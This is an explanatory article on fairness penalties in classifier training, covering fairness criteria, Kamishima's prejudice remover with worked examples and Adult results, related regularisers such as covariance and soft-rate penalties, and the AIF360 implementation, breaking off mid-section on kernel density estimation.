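# Fairness penalties in training: the prejudice remover, MinDiff and related regularisers

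## What is a fairness penalty, and what does it try to equalise?

A fairness penalty is a term in a machine-learning model's training loss that grows when the model treats demographic groups differently. The training loss is the number that an algorithm reduces as it fits a model to data, and it ordinarily measures only prediction error. With a penalty added, the algorithm has to limit both prediction error and the disparity between groups, and the engineer chooses how much weight each gets. An early example is the prejudice remover, which Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues built into logistic regression in *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer* (2012). Google's MinDiff (2019) is a later one. Engineers usually use these penalties in models that inform decisions about credit, hiring, insurance or criminal risk, where errors may affect some groups more than others.

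### Scores, thresholds and the Adult data

Most of these models are binary classifiers. A lending model, for example, uses an applicant's features (debts, income, repayment history) to compute a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the applicant would repay. The bank lends if the score is above a chosen threshold. The chapter *Classification* in Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* shows that a threshold of 1/2 on the true probability minimises the error rate. A different threshold is better when one kind of error costs more than the other. If a bad loan loses six times what a good loan earns, the ratio the chapter uses for illustration, the bank should lend only when the chance of repayment exceeds 6/7, or about 86%.

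Withholding the sensitive attribute S, the group variable (such as sex or race) across which one compares outcomes, is not enough to keep such a model from discriminating. The Adult dataset, a common test bed in this field, provides an example. It contains US census records, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. About 30% of the men and 11% of the women do, so the labels themselves contain a gap of 0.19. In *Three naive Bayes approaches for discrimination-free classification*, Calders and Verwer (2010) used naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats features as independent of one another within each income class. According to Kamishima and colleagues' account of the analysis, the gap in the model's predictions was 0.34 with sex among the features and 0.28 without it, still wider than in the labels.

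The other columns carry the missing information. Adult, for example, records each person's family relationship, with values that include "husband" and "wife". Barocas and colleagues give a subtler proxy, visits to pinterest.com, which were slightly correlated with being female in the United States when they wrote. One such feature is little help in predicting a person's sex, but a browsing history contains many, and together they can predict it fairly accurately. Kamishima and colleagues call the result a red-lining effect, after the practice of drawing lines on maps around minority neighbourhoods.

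Whether the gap widens depends on the model. In the same team's runs on Adult, logistic regression produced a gap of 0.189 with sex as an input and 0.184 without it, so it roughly reproduced the disparity in the labels, and dropping the attribute again made almost no difference.

### Three criteria on one table

"Treating groups differently" can mean several things. Take 200 invented loan applicants in two groups, and a bank that has already made its decisions:

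| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 60 | 40 |
| Would repay, and the bank approves | 48 | 24 |
| Would default | 40 | 60 |
| Would default, but the bank approves | 12 | 9 |
| All approvals | 60 of 100 | 33 of 100 |

*Demographic parity* requires every group to receive the positive decision at the same rate. The rates here are 0.60 and 0.33, so the gap (the absolute difference between them) is 0.27.

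*Equality of opportunity* requires one error rate to be the same in every group. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) defines it for people with the good outcome, so people who would repay should have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to. The bank wrongly refuses 12 of 60 such people in group A and 16 of 40 in group B, which gives false negative rates of 0.20 and 0.40 and a gap of 0.20. If the positive label is something nobody wants, such as a flag for fraud, it is more natural to equalise the false positive rate.

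*Equalised odds* requires both error rates to match across groups. The false positive rates are 12/40 (0.30) and 9/60 (0.15), so the second gap is 0.15. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (Xian, Wan and Zhao, 2025) combines the two gaps into one number by taking the larger, which here is 0.20.

These criteria conflict. If the bank could foresee every repayment, it would approve 60 people in group A and 40 in group B without making any errors. Both error gaps would be zero, but the demographic parity gap would be 0.20. To close it, the bank would have to refuse people who would repay or lend to people who would default. Hardt and colleagues raise this objection to demographic parity. They also object that it allows careful selection in one group and careless selection in the other, as long as the approval rates match.

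Suppose instead that the bank gives group B the same error rates as group A. It approves 32 of the 40 who would repay and 18 of the 60 who would default. That makes 50 approvals against group A's 60, a demographic parity gap of 0.10. Barocas and colleagues prove that, for binary outcomes, if the groups differ in how often the outcome occurs and the score carries any information about the outcome, the score cannot satisfy both demographic parity and equal error rates. Error-rate criteria also have a weakness, which is that they accept the recorded outcome as the measure of merit. Where past injustice shaped those records, equal error rates leave it in place. A designer therefore has to choose and defend a criterion before writing any penalty.

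### Prediction loss plus λ times penalty

The general objective is short. Training looks for the model parameters θ that minimise

total loss(θ) = prediction loss(θ) + λ × penalty(θ)

where λ, the penalty weight, is a number of zero or more that the engineer sets. At λ = 0 the penalty disappears and training yields the ordinary classifier. At the other extreme, Buyl, Defrance and De Bie (2023), in *FAIRRET*, consider a "strict" penalty, one that equals zero exactly when the model meets the criterion. As λ goes to infinity, minimising the total loss becomes equivalent to choosing the model with the lowest prediction loss among those that meet the criterion exactly. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, established the matching result for lending policies: the optimal policies run from the profit-maximising one at λ = 0 to the fully constrained one in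 the limit.

A small gap means little unless the model's error is also known, because a model that gives everybody the same answer has no gap under any of the three definitions. On the Adult dataset, a model that predicts a low income for everyone would have a gap of zero and still be right about 76% of the time.

What happens between the extremes is clearest in a result of Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*. They study a penalty on the signed difference between two groups' approval rates and write down the best possible decision rule. Let p be the probability that a person would repay, and q the probability that the person belongs to the favoured group, both judged from the person's features. If the two kinds of error cost the same, the rule is to approve when

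p > 1/2 + λ × (q − the favoured group's share of the population)

With groups of equal size and λ = 0.2, an applicant who is 90% likely to belong to the favoured group needs a p above 0.58, while one who is 10% likely to belong to it needs a p above only 0.42. The penalty shifts each applicant's threshold according to how likely they are to belong to the favoured group.

The same formula shows how a large λ can go wrong. If the model knows each person's group, q is 1 or 0, and at λ = 1 the two thresholds become 1 and 0, so nobody in the favoured group gets a loan and practically everybody in the other group does. A signed penalty keeps pushing the model past parity, so the limit that Buyl and colleagues describe does not apply to it. Song and colleagues also find that in the smooth versions used for training, the objective can have no minimum once λ passes a finite value.

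### Why training needs a surrogate

The gap in decisions is hard to use directly as a penalty with gradient descent, the method that trains nearly all modern models. Gradient descent works out how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, then takes a small step downhill. But the gap depends on how many people score above the threshold. If an applicant's score rises from 0.47 to 0.48 and the threshold is 0.5, no decision changes, the gap in the table stays at 0.27, and the gradient is zero. If the score then crosses 0.5, the gap jumps by 0.01. Because the gap is flat between jumps, the algorithm has no slope to follow. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) explains that the indicator function, which marks who lies above the threshold, makes the problem neither differentiable nor convex. Exact methods can search over the discrete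 decisions, but Song and colleagues note that they require a lot of computation and scale badly to large datasets.

Penalties therefore act on a surrogate, a smooth quantity that stands in for the gap. The simplest choice is to skip the threshold and compare the groups' average scores. Another is to soften the step. *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees* (2023) lists two standard replacements, where t is the distance of a score above the threshold:

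- the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−at)), where a sets the steepness
- the hinge, max(0, t + 1), which lies on or above the step everywhere and so overstates approvals

With a = 10 in the sigmoid, an applicant 0.05 above the threshold counts as 0.62 of an approval and one 0.05 below it as 0.38, so any small change in a score now changes the count. Increasing a makes the sigmoid follow the true step more closely but leaves almost no gradient for people far from the threshold. The prejudice remover and MinDiff use other approximations, the first based on the mutual information between prediction and group, the second on the distance between the groups' score distributions. Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018) warn in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* that a model trained on a relaxed version of a fairness requirement may overshoot the original requirement or fail to meet it.

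### Before, during and after training

A fairness penalty is a form of in-processing, which means it changes the training itself. Pre-processing changes the data before training, for instance by reweighting records or by transforming the features until they carry no information about S. If the transformation succeeds completely, any model trained on the new features alone satisfies demographic parity. Post-processing adjusts the outputs of a trained model without changing the model.

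The simplest post-processing method gives each group its own threshold. The bank in the table could lower group B's threshold until it approves 32 of the 40 people who would repay, which matches group A's rate of 0.80 and satisfies equality of opportunity. Hardt and colleagues show that one fixed threshold per group is enough for that criterion if the scores are continuous. Equalised odds is harder because two rates must both match, and the bank may need to use a weighted coin toss for applicants whose scores fall between two cut-offs.

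Barocas and colleagues say that in-processing has the potential to perform best, because training can take the fairness criterion into account from the start. However, it requires access to the data and the training pipeline, whereas post-processing works on any finished model. Researchers have mostly favoured in-processing. *FRAPPÉ* (Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of 341 methods, of which more than 200 used in-processing and 56 used post-processing.

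### Who needs to know the sensitive attribute

A penalty normally needs S for at least part of the training data, because computing a gap between groups requires group labels. The finished model is attribute-aware if it also receives S when it makes a prediction, and attribute-blind if it does not. Group-specific thresholds are attribute-aware by construction, as is the original prejudice remover, which learns separate weights for each group and needs S to select them. MinDiff can produce attribute-blind models, and Xian and colleagues use it that way.

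The distinction matters in practice because a deployed system often does not know its users' race or sex. It also matters legally. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2018), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, separate treatment disparity, where an algorithm formally treats members of different groups differently, from impact disparity, where outcomes differ between groups even if nobody intended it. Methods that use S only in training try to reduce impact disparity without introducing treatment disparity.

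A model without access to the protected attribute may still treat groups differently. The rule of Song and colleagues needs only q, an estimate of the group from the other features. In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) present a case where an in-processing method produces group-specific thresholds without access to the attribute.

### Trade-off curves and the Pareto front

Because neither error nor gap means much alone, researchers report them in pairs. They train the same method repeatedly with different values of λ, record the error and the gap each time, and plot the results as a trade-off curve. Suppose four runs give these pairs:

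| Run | Error | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

Run 2 has both a lower error and a smaller gap than run 3, so there is no reason to choose run 3 on these two measures. The choice among the other three runs depends on how much error one would accept for a smaller gap.

The Pareto front consists of the achievable pairs that no other achievable pair beats on one measure while at least matching on the other. The front therefore depends on which models count as achievable. Wilms and Heitz count every possible decision rule, including rules that use S, and prove that for a wide class of fairness measures the front consists of group-specific threshold rules applied to each person's probability of success. Its position depends on the population, what the decision-maker values and the chosen fairness measure, but not on the technique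 used, so penalties, data changes and post-processing can all be compared against the same front.

A method's trade-off curve can lie well short of that front. The review *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) presents tuning penalty weights as a natural way to explore the front. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026), however, trains logistic regression on US employment data under a wide range of penalty weights, plots the resulting path beside the Pareto front, and argues that penalty methods do not necessarily reach the front. Its penalty concerns fairness between individuals and its axes are the two groups' losses, so the result does not carry over directly to curves of error against gap. Still, it is a reason not to assume that increasing λ gives the smallest gap possible at the resulting level of error.

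## How does the prejudice remover work?

The prejudice remover is a fairness penalty designed to move probabilistic classifiers towards demographic parity. It measures how much information a model's predictions carry about each person's group, and training reduces both this amount and the prediction error. Toshihiro Kamishima, Shotaro Akaho, Hideki Asoh and Jun Sakuma published it in 2012, after a less successful attempt in 2011.

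### Three causes of unfairness

Kamishima and colleagues trace unfair predictions to three causes: prejudice, underestimation and negative legacy.

*Prejudice* here has nothing to do with attitudes. It means a statistical dependence on the sensitive attribute S, and it comes in three forms:

- Direct prejudice: the model uses S as an input. Dropping S from the model removes it.
- Indirect prejudice: the predictions depend statistically on S, by whatever route. The red-lining effect is an example. Removing it means making the predictions independent of S, which is demographic parity.
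- Latent prejudice: the other features depend on S, although the predictions do not. Suppose a feature is the sum of two unrelated quantities, one that drives the outcome and one that tracks the group. No decision suffers, but using the feature might still break a rule against handling group information at all.

*Underestimation* comes from having too little data. A classifier tends to discard rare patterns, so its predictions may be less favourable to a small group than the training labels are. According to the team, this tendency is why naive Bayes widened the gap on the Adult dataset.

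*Negative legacy* is unfair sampling or labelling in the training data. If a bank has always refused minority applicants without assessing them, its records contain few such applicants. If it assessed them unfairly, the labels are wrong. Either fault is hard to detect from the data alone, though a small set of fairly labelled records could help to correct it.

The penalty addresses only indirect prejudice. It leaves out latent prejudice because few laws demand its removal, and negative legacy because correcting it usually requires extra information.

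### From mutual information to a penalty

The measure of indirect prejudice is the mutual information between the prediction Y and the group S. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent. The team calls it the *prejudice index*:

PI = Σ P(y, s) × ln [ P(y, s) / (P(y) × P(s)) ]

The sum runs over both outcomes y and all groups s. If y and s are independent, P(y, s) equals P(y) × P(s), so every logarithm is zero. A normalised version, NPI, divides PI by √(H(Y) × H(S)), where H is entropy, a measure of how uncertain a variable is. NPI ranges from 0 to 1.

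To compute the index during training, the team first simplifies the fraction P(y, s) / (P(y) × P(s)) to P(y | s) / P(y), the rate of outcome y within the group divided by its rate among everybody. Because the population is unknown, they then estimate both rates from the training records, counting each person towards an outcome according to the model's predicted probability of it.

That leaves P(y | s). Strictly, it requires an integral of the model's prediction over every combination of features that members of the group might have, which takes too much computation when there are many features. Kamishima and colleagues use a sample mean instead: they average the predicted probabilities of the group's members in the training data. P(y) is the same average over everyone. Leaving out a constant factor of one over the number of people, the penalty is

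penalty = Σ over people i and outcomes y of M(y | xᵢ, sᵢ) × ln [ P(y | sᵢ) / P(y) ]

where M(y | xᵢ, sᵢ) is the model's probability of outcome y for a person with features xᵢ in group sᵢ.

Four invented applicants are enough to show the calculation:

| Applicant | Group | Predicted probability | Contribution to penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.8 | 0.167 |
| 2 | A | 0.6 | −0.002 |
| 3 | B | 0.4 | −0.002 |
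| 4 | B | 0.2 | 0.167 |

The average probability is 0.7 in group A, 0.3 in group B and 0.5 overall. Applicant 1 therefore contributes 0.8 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.3/0.5), which is 0.269 − 0.102 = 0.167. The four contributions add up to a penalty of 0.33. Dividing by four gives a PI of 0.08, and dividing that by 0.69, the entropy of an even split, gives an NPI of 0.12.

The predictions affect the penalty only through the group averages. Raising either group A applicant's probability by 0.01 adds a little over 0.008 to the penalty, and raising either group B applicant's by 0.01 subtracts about as much. If the two averages were equal, the penalty would be zero, no matter how the probabilities varied within each group. The penalty is smooth, so gradient methods can reduce it.

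### Why the 2011 version failed

Kamishima and Akaho (2011), in *Fairness-Aware Learning*, had tried an approximation that needed less computation. They averaged the features of a group's members, then computed the model's probability for an imaginary person with those average features.

But logistic regression passes a weighted sum of the features through the S-shaped sigmoid function, so the probability for the average person is not the average probability. Suppose two people have weighted sums of 4 and −2. Their probabilities are 0.98 and 0.12, which average 0.55, while the average person has a weighted sum of 1 and a probability of 0.73.

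On Adult, the 2011 penalty worked only at low weights. When the penalty weight η was 1, the gap fell from 0.188 to 0.110. At η = 2 it rose to 0.444, and at η = 10 it was −0.297, meaning women received the high-income prediction more often than men. Accuracy at η = 10 was 0.588, far below that of a constant prediction. Kamishima and Akaho suspected numerical instability but were still looking for the cause. The 2012 paper says only that the approach gave poor approximations. Another possible explanation is that the formula mixes real people's probabilities with those of imaginary average people, so it is no longer a mutual information and can fall below zero. Minimising it can then reward something other than independence, and a larger η increases that reward.

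The 2011 paper also proposed an alternative penalty, the "unfairness hater". It rewards the model for its distance from the most unfair predictor possible, one that uses only S. This distance has no upper limit, so once η passed 1 the reward outweighed the prediction loss and the model put everybody in one class.

### The full objective

The 2012 version minimises

total loss = −Σ ln M(yᵢ | xᵢ, sᵢ) + η × penalty + (λ/2) × Σ ‖wₛ‖²

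The first term is the usual loss for logistic regression, which is small when the model gives high probability to the actual outcome. The last is an L2 term, the sum of the squared weights, which discourages large weights to reduce overfitting. Here λ scales the L2 term and η scales the fairness penalty. When the paper restates the objective for logistic regression, it omits the first minus sign, so copying the formula literally would train the model to predict badly. Holistic AI's *Prejudice Remover Regularizer*, the documentation for a later software version, has the correct sign.

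Each group has its own weight vector wₛ, and the predicted probability for a person is the sigmoid of x · wₛ. By the team's own definition, this use of S is direct prejudice, which the method allows in order to reduce indirect prejudice.

Training begins with an ordinary logistic regression fitted to each group separately. A conjugate gradient method, which is related to gradient descent, then lowers the total loss.

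### Results on Adult

Kamishima and colleagues tested the method on 16,281 Adult records with 13 features besides sex. They fixed λ at 1 and averaged the results over five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set. The gap below is the men's rate of high-income predictions minus the women's, so it can be negative. NMI measures how much the predictions reveal about the true income label, just as NPI measures how much they reveal about sex.

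| Method | Accuracy | Gap | NPI (sex) | NMI (income) | PI/MI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.851 | 0.189 | 0.052 | 0.267 | 0.210 |
| Logistic regression without sex | 0.850 | 0.184 | 0.049 | 0.266 | 0.199 |
| Prejudice remover, η = 5 | 0.842 | 0.143 | 0.042 | 0.240 | 0.191 |
| Prejudice remover, η = 15 | 0.801 | 0.050 | 0.024 | 0.158 | 0.162 |
| Prejudice remover, η = 30 | 0.769 | 0.010 | 0.017 | 0.046 | 0.394 |
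| Two-naive-Bayes | 0.813 | −0.002 | 0.000004 | 0.191 | 0.00002 |

At η = 5, the penalty removes about a quarter of the gap and lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point. At η = 15, it removes about three quarters of the gap, and accuracy is five percentage points below that of plain logistic regression.

At η = 30, the model appears to reach near-perfect parity, but its accuracy of 0.769 is less than one percentage point higher than that of predicting a low income for everyone. According to UCI, the University of California, Irvine repository that distributes the Adult dataset, 76.07% of all records in Adult are in the low-income class.

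The other figures in that row suggest that the model came close to doing just that. A model that predicts a high income for 1% of men and almost no women would have a gap of about 0.010 and an NPI of about 0.017. This may be because a heavy penalty pulls the predicted probabilities towards the overall rate of about 0.24, so that hardly anyone remains above the threshold of 0.5.

This also explains the last column. PI/MI is the predictions' information about sex divided by their information about income, so a lower value is better. It falls until η = 15, then more than doubles by η = 30, because the NPI falls by only about 30% while the NMI falls by about 70%. The predictions lose most of their information about income but keep much of their information about sex, because the few remaining high-income predictions go almost entirely to men.

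### The two-naive-Bayes method

The strongest competitor in the table, Calders and Verwer's two-naive-Bayes method, has no fairness penalty. It fits a separate naive Bayes model for each sex, then adjusts in small steps the counts of high and low incomes that set the models' starting odds, until the gap in predicted classes no longer favours men. When the models predict fewer high incomes than the data contain, the method raises the women's count of high incomes; otherwise it lowers the men's. This keeps the overall share of positive predictions near its original level.

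The two-naive-Bayes method, with an accuracy of 0.813 and a gap of −0.002, beats the prejudice remover at η = 15 on both measures. Kamishima and colleagues concede that their method removes prejudice less efficiently. But they argue that the two-naive-Bayes method changes only the starting odds for each group, so in credit scoring it would raise the scores of all members of the disadvantaged group alike, whatever their ability to repay. The prejudice remover can change the weight of each feature, so it could rely more on features that predict repayment without revealing the group.

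### The synthetic experiment

To test this argument, the team generated 20,000 artificial records. Each record belongs to group 0 or group 1 with equal chance and has a random number ε from a standard normal distribution. The first feature is ε. The second is ε + 1 in group 1 and ε − 1 in group 0, so it also carries information about the group. The label is positive if the features add up to zero or more, which requires an ε of at least −0.5 in group 1 and at least 0.5 in group 0. About 69% of group 1 and 31% of group 0 therefore have positive labels.

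The learned weights were:

| | First feature | Second feature | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| η = 0, group 0 | 11.3 | 11.3 | −0.0257 |
| η = 0, group 1 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 0.0595 |
| η = 150, group 0 | 55.3 | −53.0 | −53.6 |
| η = 150, group 1 | 56.1 | −54.1 | 53.6 |

Without the penalty, the model reproduces the labelling rule almost exactly. At η = 150, the two features nearly cancel. For group 0 the weighted sum is

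55.3ε − 53.0(ε − 1) − 53.6 = 2.3ε − 0.6

which is positive when ε exceeds 0.26, as it does for 40% of people. For group 1 it is

56.1ε − 54.1(ε + 1) + 53.6 = 2.0ε − 0.5

which is positive when ε exceeds 0.25, again for 40%. Because large numbers cancel here, the rounding of the published weights matters, and the true shares could lie anywhere from about 38% to 42%. Even so, the gap has shrunk from 0.38 to a few hundredths at most.

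These weights imply an accuracy of about 0.81, and no rule that satisfies demographic parity could do noticeably better on this data. The two groups are the same size, and their rates of positive labels differ by 0.38. A rule that gives both groups the same positive rate must therefore misclassify at least 19% of people, which is half that difference.

Kamishima and colleagues conclude that the method tends to ignore features that depend on S, because the second feature has a smaller absolute weight than the first. This is weak evidence, since 53.0 is barely smaller than 55.3 and the two features differ only by a constant within each group. A model with separate weights for each group can therefore shift weight between them without changing its scores. For example, weights of 1.3, 1.0 and 0.4 would give everyone in group 0 exactly the same score as the published weights, with a far smaller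 L2 term. Unless λ was zero for this run, the published weights do not minimise the objective, and the optimiser had probably stopped early. A better test would use two features with independent information about the label.

### Instability at high weights

On the synthetic data, results became erratic once η exceeded 200. The team attributes this to the objective's many local minima, points where every small step makes the objective worse even though a better solution exists elsewhere. Ordinary logistic regression has no such points because its loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, so every downhill path leads to the bottom.

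The prejudice remover's objective is not convex in the model's weights. The mutual information is convex in the predicted probabilities, but the sigmoid makes those probabilities a nonlinear function of the weights, which are what training adjusts. The non-convexity has little effect when η is small, because the convex prediction loss dominates, but when η is large, the final model depends on the initial weights. A user who raises η from one run to the next may then reach a different local minimum each time, which is one reason a sweep over η can produce a ragged trade-off curve.

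### Equal probabilities, unequal decisions

The two-naive-Bayes method, which has no penalty, came much closer to a zero gap than the prejudice remover did. In *Model-based and actual independence for fairness-aware classification*, Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2017) traced much of the difference to the decision threshold. The prejudice remover aims at *model-based independence*, which holds when the average predicted probability is the same for each group. The people concerned are affected by *actual independence*, which holds when the decisions are independent of the group. The two-naive-Bayes method checks the decisions themselves.

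The two kinds of independence would be the same if a bank made each decision by lottery, approving someone with a probability of 0.6 six times out of ten, but banks use thresholds. Suppose both applicants in group A have a probability of 0.6, while the two in group B have 0.9 and 0.3. Both groups average 0.6, so the penalty is zero. But with a threshold of 0.5, the bank approves both applicants in group A and only one in group B.

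This can happen even when the model's probabilities are perfectly correct. The 2017 paper sets up a population with one yes-or-no feature, and the overall rate of positive outcomes can take any value. Set it at 0.4 in both groups, and the paper's other numbers give:

| | Share with the feature | Probability with it | Probability without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 32% | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| Group 1 | 34% | 0.47 | 0.36 |

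The average probability is 0.4 in each group, so outcome and group are independent. With a threshold of 0.5, 32% of group 0 get a positive decision and nobody in group 1 does. The feature is more informative in group 0, so the probabilities there vary more and some exceed the threshold.

Kamishima and colleagues identify a second source of error, model bias, which arises when the distribution a model estimates differs from the population's real distribution. It affects naive Bayes, which models the features as well as the outcome. Logistic regression with the prejudice remover avoids model bias because the penalty averages over real records, so for this method the error comes entirely from the threshold.

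They then built a version of the prejudice remover that computes the mutual information from the thresholded decisions. This removes the mismatch but leaves the penalty without a useful gradient, so they had to use Powell's method, which searches by trying out values. They compared the two versions on Adult and on a Dutch census dataset of 60,420 people, where the task is to predict whether someone has a high-income profession and S is again sex. They set η to 30 for the original penalty, just below the point where accuracy began to fall, and to 10,000 for the new one.

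| | Adult: accuracy | Adult: gap | Adult: predicted positive | Dutch: accuracy | Dutch: gap | Dutch: predicted positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression without sex | 0.862 | 0.172 | 18.5% | 0.819 | 0.171 | 42.2% |
| Penalty on probabilities | 0.814 | 0.056 | 5.0% | 0.790 | 0.161 | 32.0% |
| Penalty on decisions | 0.828 | 0.008 | 24.1% | 0.716 | 0.001 | 63.5% |
| Two-naive-Bayes | 0.825 | 0.000 | 23.4% | 0.757 | −0.003 | 47.4% |

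On Adult, the new penalty improves every measure. The original predicts a high income for only 5% of people, although 23.5% have one, and finds 21% of the true high earners. The 2012 results showed the same shift towards predicting a low income for everyone. The new version, which works on decisions, finds 65% of the true high earners and nearly closes the gap.

Both versions do worse on the Dutch data. The original penalty lowers accuracy by three points and leaves the gap almost unchanged. The new one closes the gap but lowers accuracy by ten points, and the model gives the positive prediction to 63.5% of people when the true share is 47.6%. The two-naive-Bayes method closes the gap with a much smaller loss of accuracy. Penalising decisions therefore fixes the mismatch but does not guarantee a good trade-off between accuracy and fairness, and the loss of gradients makes a good one harder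 to find. With η above 100, the original version still put everybody in one class. Other smooth surrogates can also miss the gap in decisions, for different reasons.

Demographic parity makes most sense where the recorded labels are suspect, so lower accuracy on those labels is not always a real loss. The 2017 paper tests this with artificial data in which the fair labels are known. The team generated fair labels from 18 features unrelated to S, then an unfair set that also depended on two features linked to S. They trained every model on the unfair labels alone. Plain logistic regression matched 98.4% of the unfair labels but only 89.4% of the fair ones. The original prejudice remover matched 92.8% of the unfair labels and 92.0% of the fair ones, so it came closer to the fair labels even though it was not trained on them. The version that penalises decisions did slightly worse on the fair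 labels, at 90.6%, although its gap was smaller.

### Software

IBM's open-source toolkit AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) includes a ready-made prejudice remover. Bellamy, Dey and colleagues (2018) built the toolkit to help move fairness algorithms from research into industrial use, and its project page now lists about 15 methods for reducing bias.

The implementation is a thin wrapper. According to the comments in IBM's *Source code for aif360.algorithms.inprocessing.prejudice_remover* (2018), it uses a lightly modified copy of the original 2012 code. The wrapper writes the data to a temporary text file, runs the old program as a separate process and reads the results back. Several restrictions follow from this design:

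- It handles one sensitive attribute at a time and reduces it to two values, privileged or not. A user who wants to compare five ethnic groups has to merge them into two.
- It drops every other protected attribute from the data. If a dataset marks both sex and race as protected and the user chooses sex, the model never receives race, and nothing in the penalty limits the gap between races.
- The label must be binary.
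- Users should fill in missing values beforehand, because the old code simply inserts the column average.

AIF360 exposes only one numerical setting, η, which defaults to 1. That is a light penalty by the standards of the 2012 experiment, in which even η = 5 left a gap of 0.143 on Adult. Users cannot change the L2 weight or the starting point of the search. Holistic AI's version, *holisticai.bias.mitigation.PrejudiceRemover*, lets them change both, and the starting points it offers include zeros, random numbers and the weights of a fitted logistic regression. Choosing the starting point is useful for an objective with many local minima, because a user can train from several starting points and keep the model with the lowest total loss.

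## What other measures of group disparity can be penalised?

The prejudice remover's penalty depends only on the groups' average predicted probabilities. Other penalties compare approval rates, variances or whole score distributions. Some also accept a continuous sensitive attribute, such as age.

Four invented pairs of groups, with three people in each group, show how much depends on the choice:

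| Pair | Scores in A | Scores in B | Difference in averages | Difference in variances | Approval gap at 0.5 | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted | 0.6, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| Spread | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Skewed | 0.4, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| All approved | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

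Only the Wasserstein distance, which compares whole distributions, is above zero for all four pairs.

### Average scores

Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, use the covariance between S and a person's signed distance from the decision boundary. For a linear model they compute that distance as the weighted sum θ·x, which is positive for people the model approves:

covariance = (1/N) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄) × θ·xᵢ

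Here s̄ is the average of S over all N people. The team caps the covariance during training, but notes that an equivalent form of the problem adds a penalty to the loss instead.

With two groups, the covariance equals p(1 − p) times the difference between the groups' average weighted sums, where p is one group's share of the data. *Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines* (Olfat and Aswani, 2017) instead derives the same difference in averages by replacing the step at the threshold with a straight line. The factor p(1 − p) matters when setting λ because it falls from 0.25 for groups of equal size to about 0.05 when one group makes up 5% of the data. The same disparity then adds only about a fifth as much to the loss.

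The covariance is linear in θ, so its absolute value and its square are both convex. Adding either to the logistic regression loss therefore avoids the local minima that are a problem for the prejudice remover. The resulting model also does not need the sensitive attribute as an input.

Covariance over the whole population targets demographic parity. For equality of opportunity, *Empirical Risk Minimization Under Fairness Constraints* (Donini, Oneto and colleagues, 2018) compares only people with the positive label. Let u be the average features of these people in group A minus the average for those in group B, and let w be the model's weights. The two groups' average weighted sums then differ by w·u, and the method requires |w·u| ≤ ε.

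*Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) shows that when ε is zero, imposing the requirement is equivalent to changing the data. Suppose there are two features and u = (2, 1). The condition 2w₁ + w₂ = 0 gives w₁ = −w₂/2, so the model depends only on the combined feature x₂ − x₁/2. Among people with the positive label, this feature has the same average in both groups, because the difference between the averages is 1 − 2/2 = 0. Any linear model trained on it meets the condition, but has one fewer feature to use.

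*Penalizing Unfairness in Binary Classification* (Bechavod and Ligett, 2017) adds the same kind of difference directly to the loss, as |θ·x̄| or (θ·x̄)². Here x̄ is the difference between the groups' average features, calculated over members with the negative label for false positives and over those with the positive label for false negatives. The squared version has a gradient everywhere, including at zero.

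They illustrate this with two yes-or-no features. One is S, which matches the label 90% of the time. The other matches the label 80% of the time and is independent of S once the label is known. Without a penalty, the model classifies by S alone. It is wrong 10% of the time, and both error rates differ between the groups as much as possible. With enough weight on the penalties, the model switches to the other feature, which raises the overall error to 20% but makes both error rates equal across the groups.

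Penalties for neural networks usually use an average of predicted probabilities instead, often called a soft rate. For equalised odds, *Fair Bilevel Neural Network (FairBiNN)* (2024) computes the absolute difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities within each label class, and uses the larger of the two differences as the loss. *FNNC* (Padala and Gujar, 2018) likewise trains a neural network with terms for demographic parity, equalised odds or the ratio of approval rates. The weights of these terms are Lagrange multipliers, which training adjusts along with the model.

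Using soft rates sacrifices convexity but limits the influence of extreme cases. Suppose the weighted sums are 1, 1 and 1 in group A and −1, −1 and 5 in group B. Both averages are 1, so the covariance is zero, although the model approves everyone in A and only one person in B. The sigmoid turns these sums into average probabilities of 0.73 and 0.51, which show the disparity. *Fairness-aware Classification* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2019) gives a similar dataset where the linear surrogate is 0 but the true gap is 0.25. Soft rates can fail too, as the Spread and Skewed pairs show.

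### Approval rates and variances

Cho and colleagues (2020) estimate the approval rate itself. They replace each score with a small bell curve centred on it and add up the area above the threshold, a technique known as kernel density estimation. With a normal curve of width h and a threshold t, a group's estimated rate is

rate = (1/n) × Σ Φ((scoreᵢ − t)/h)

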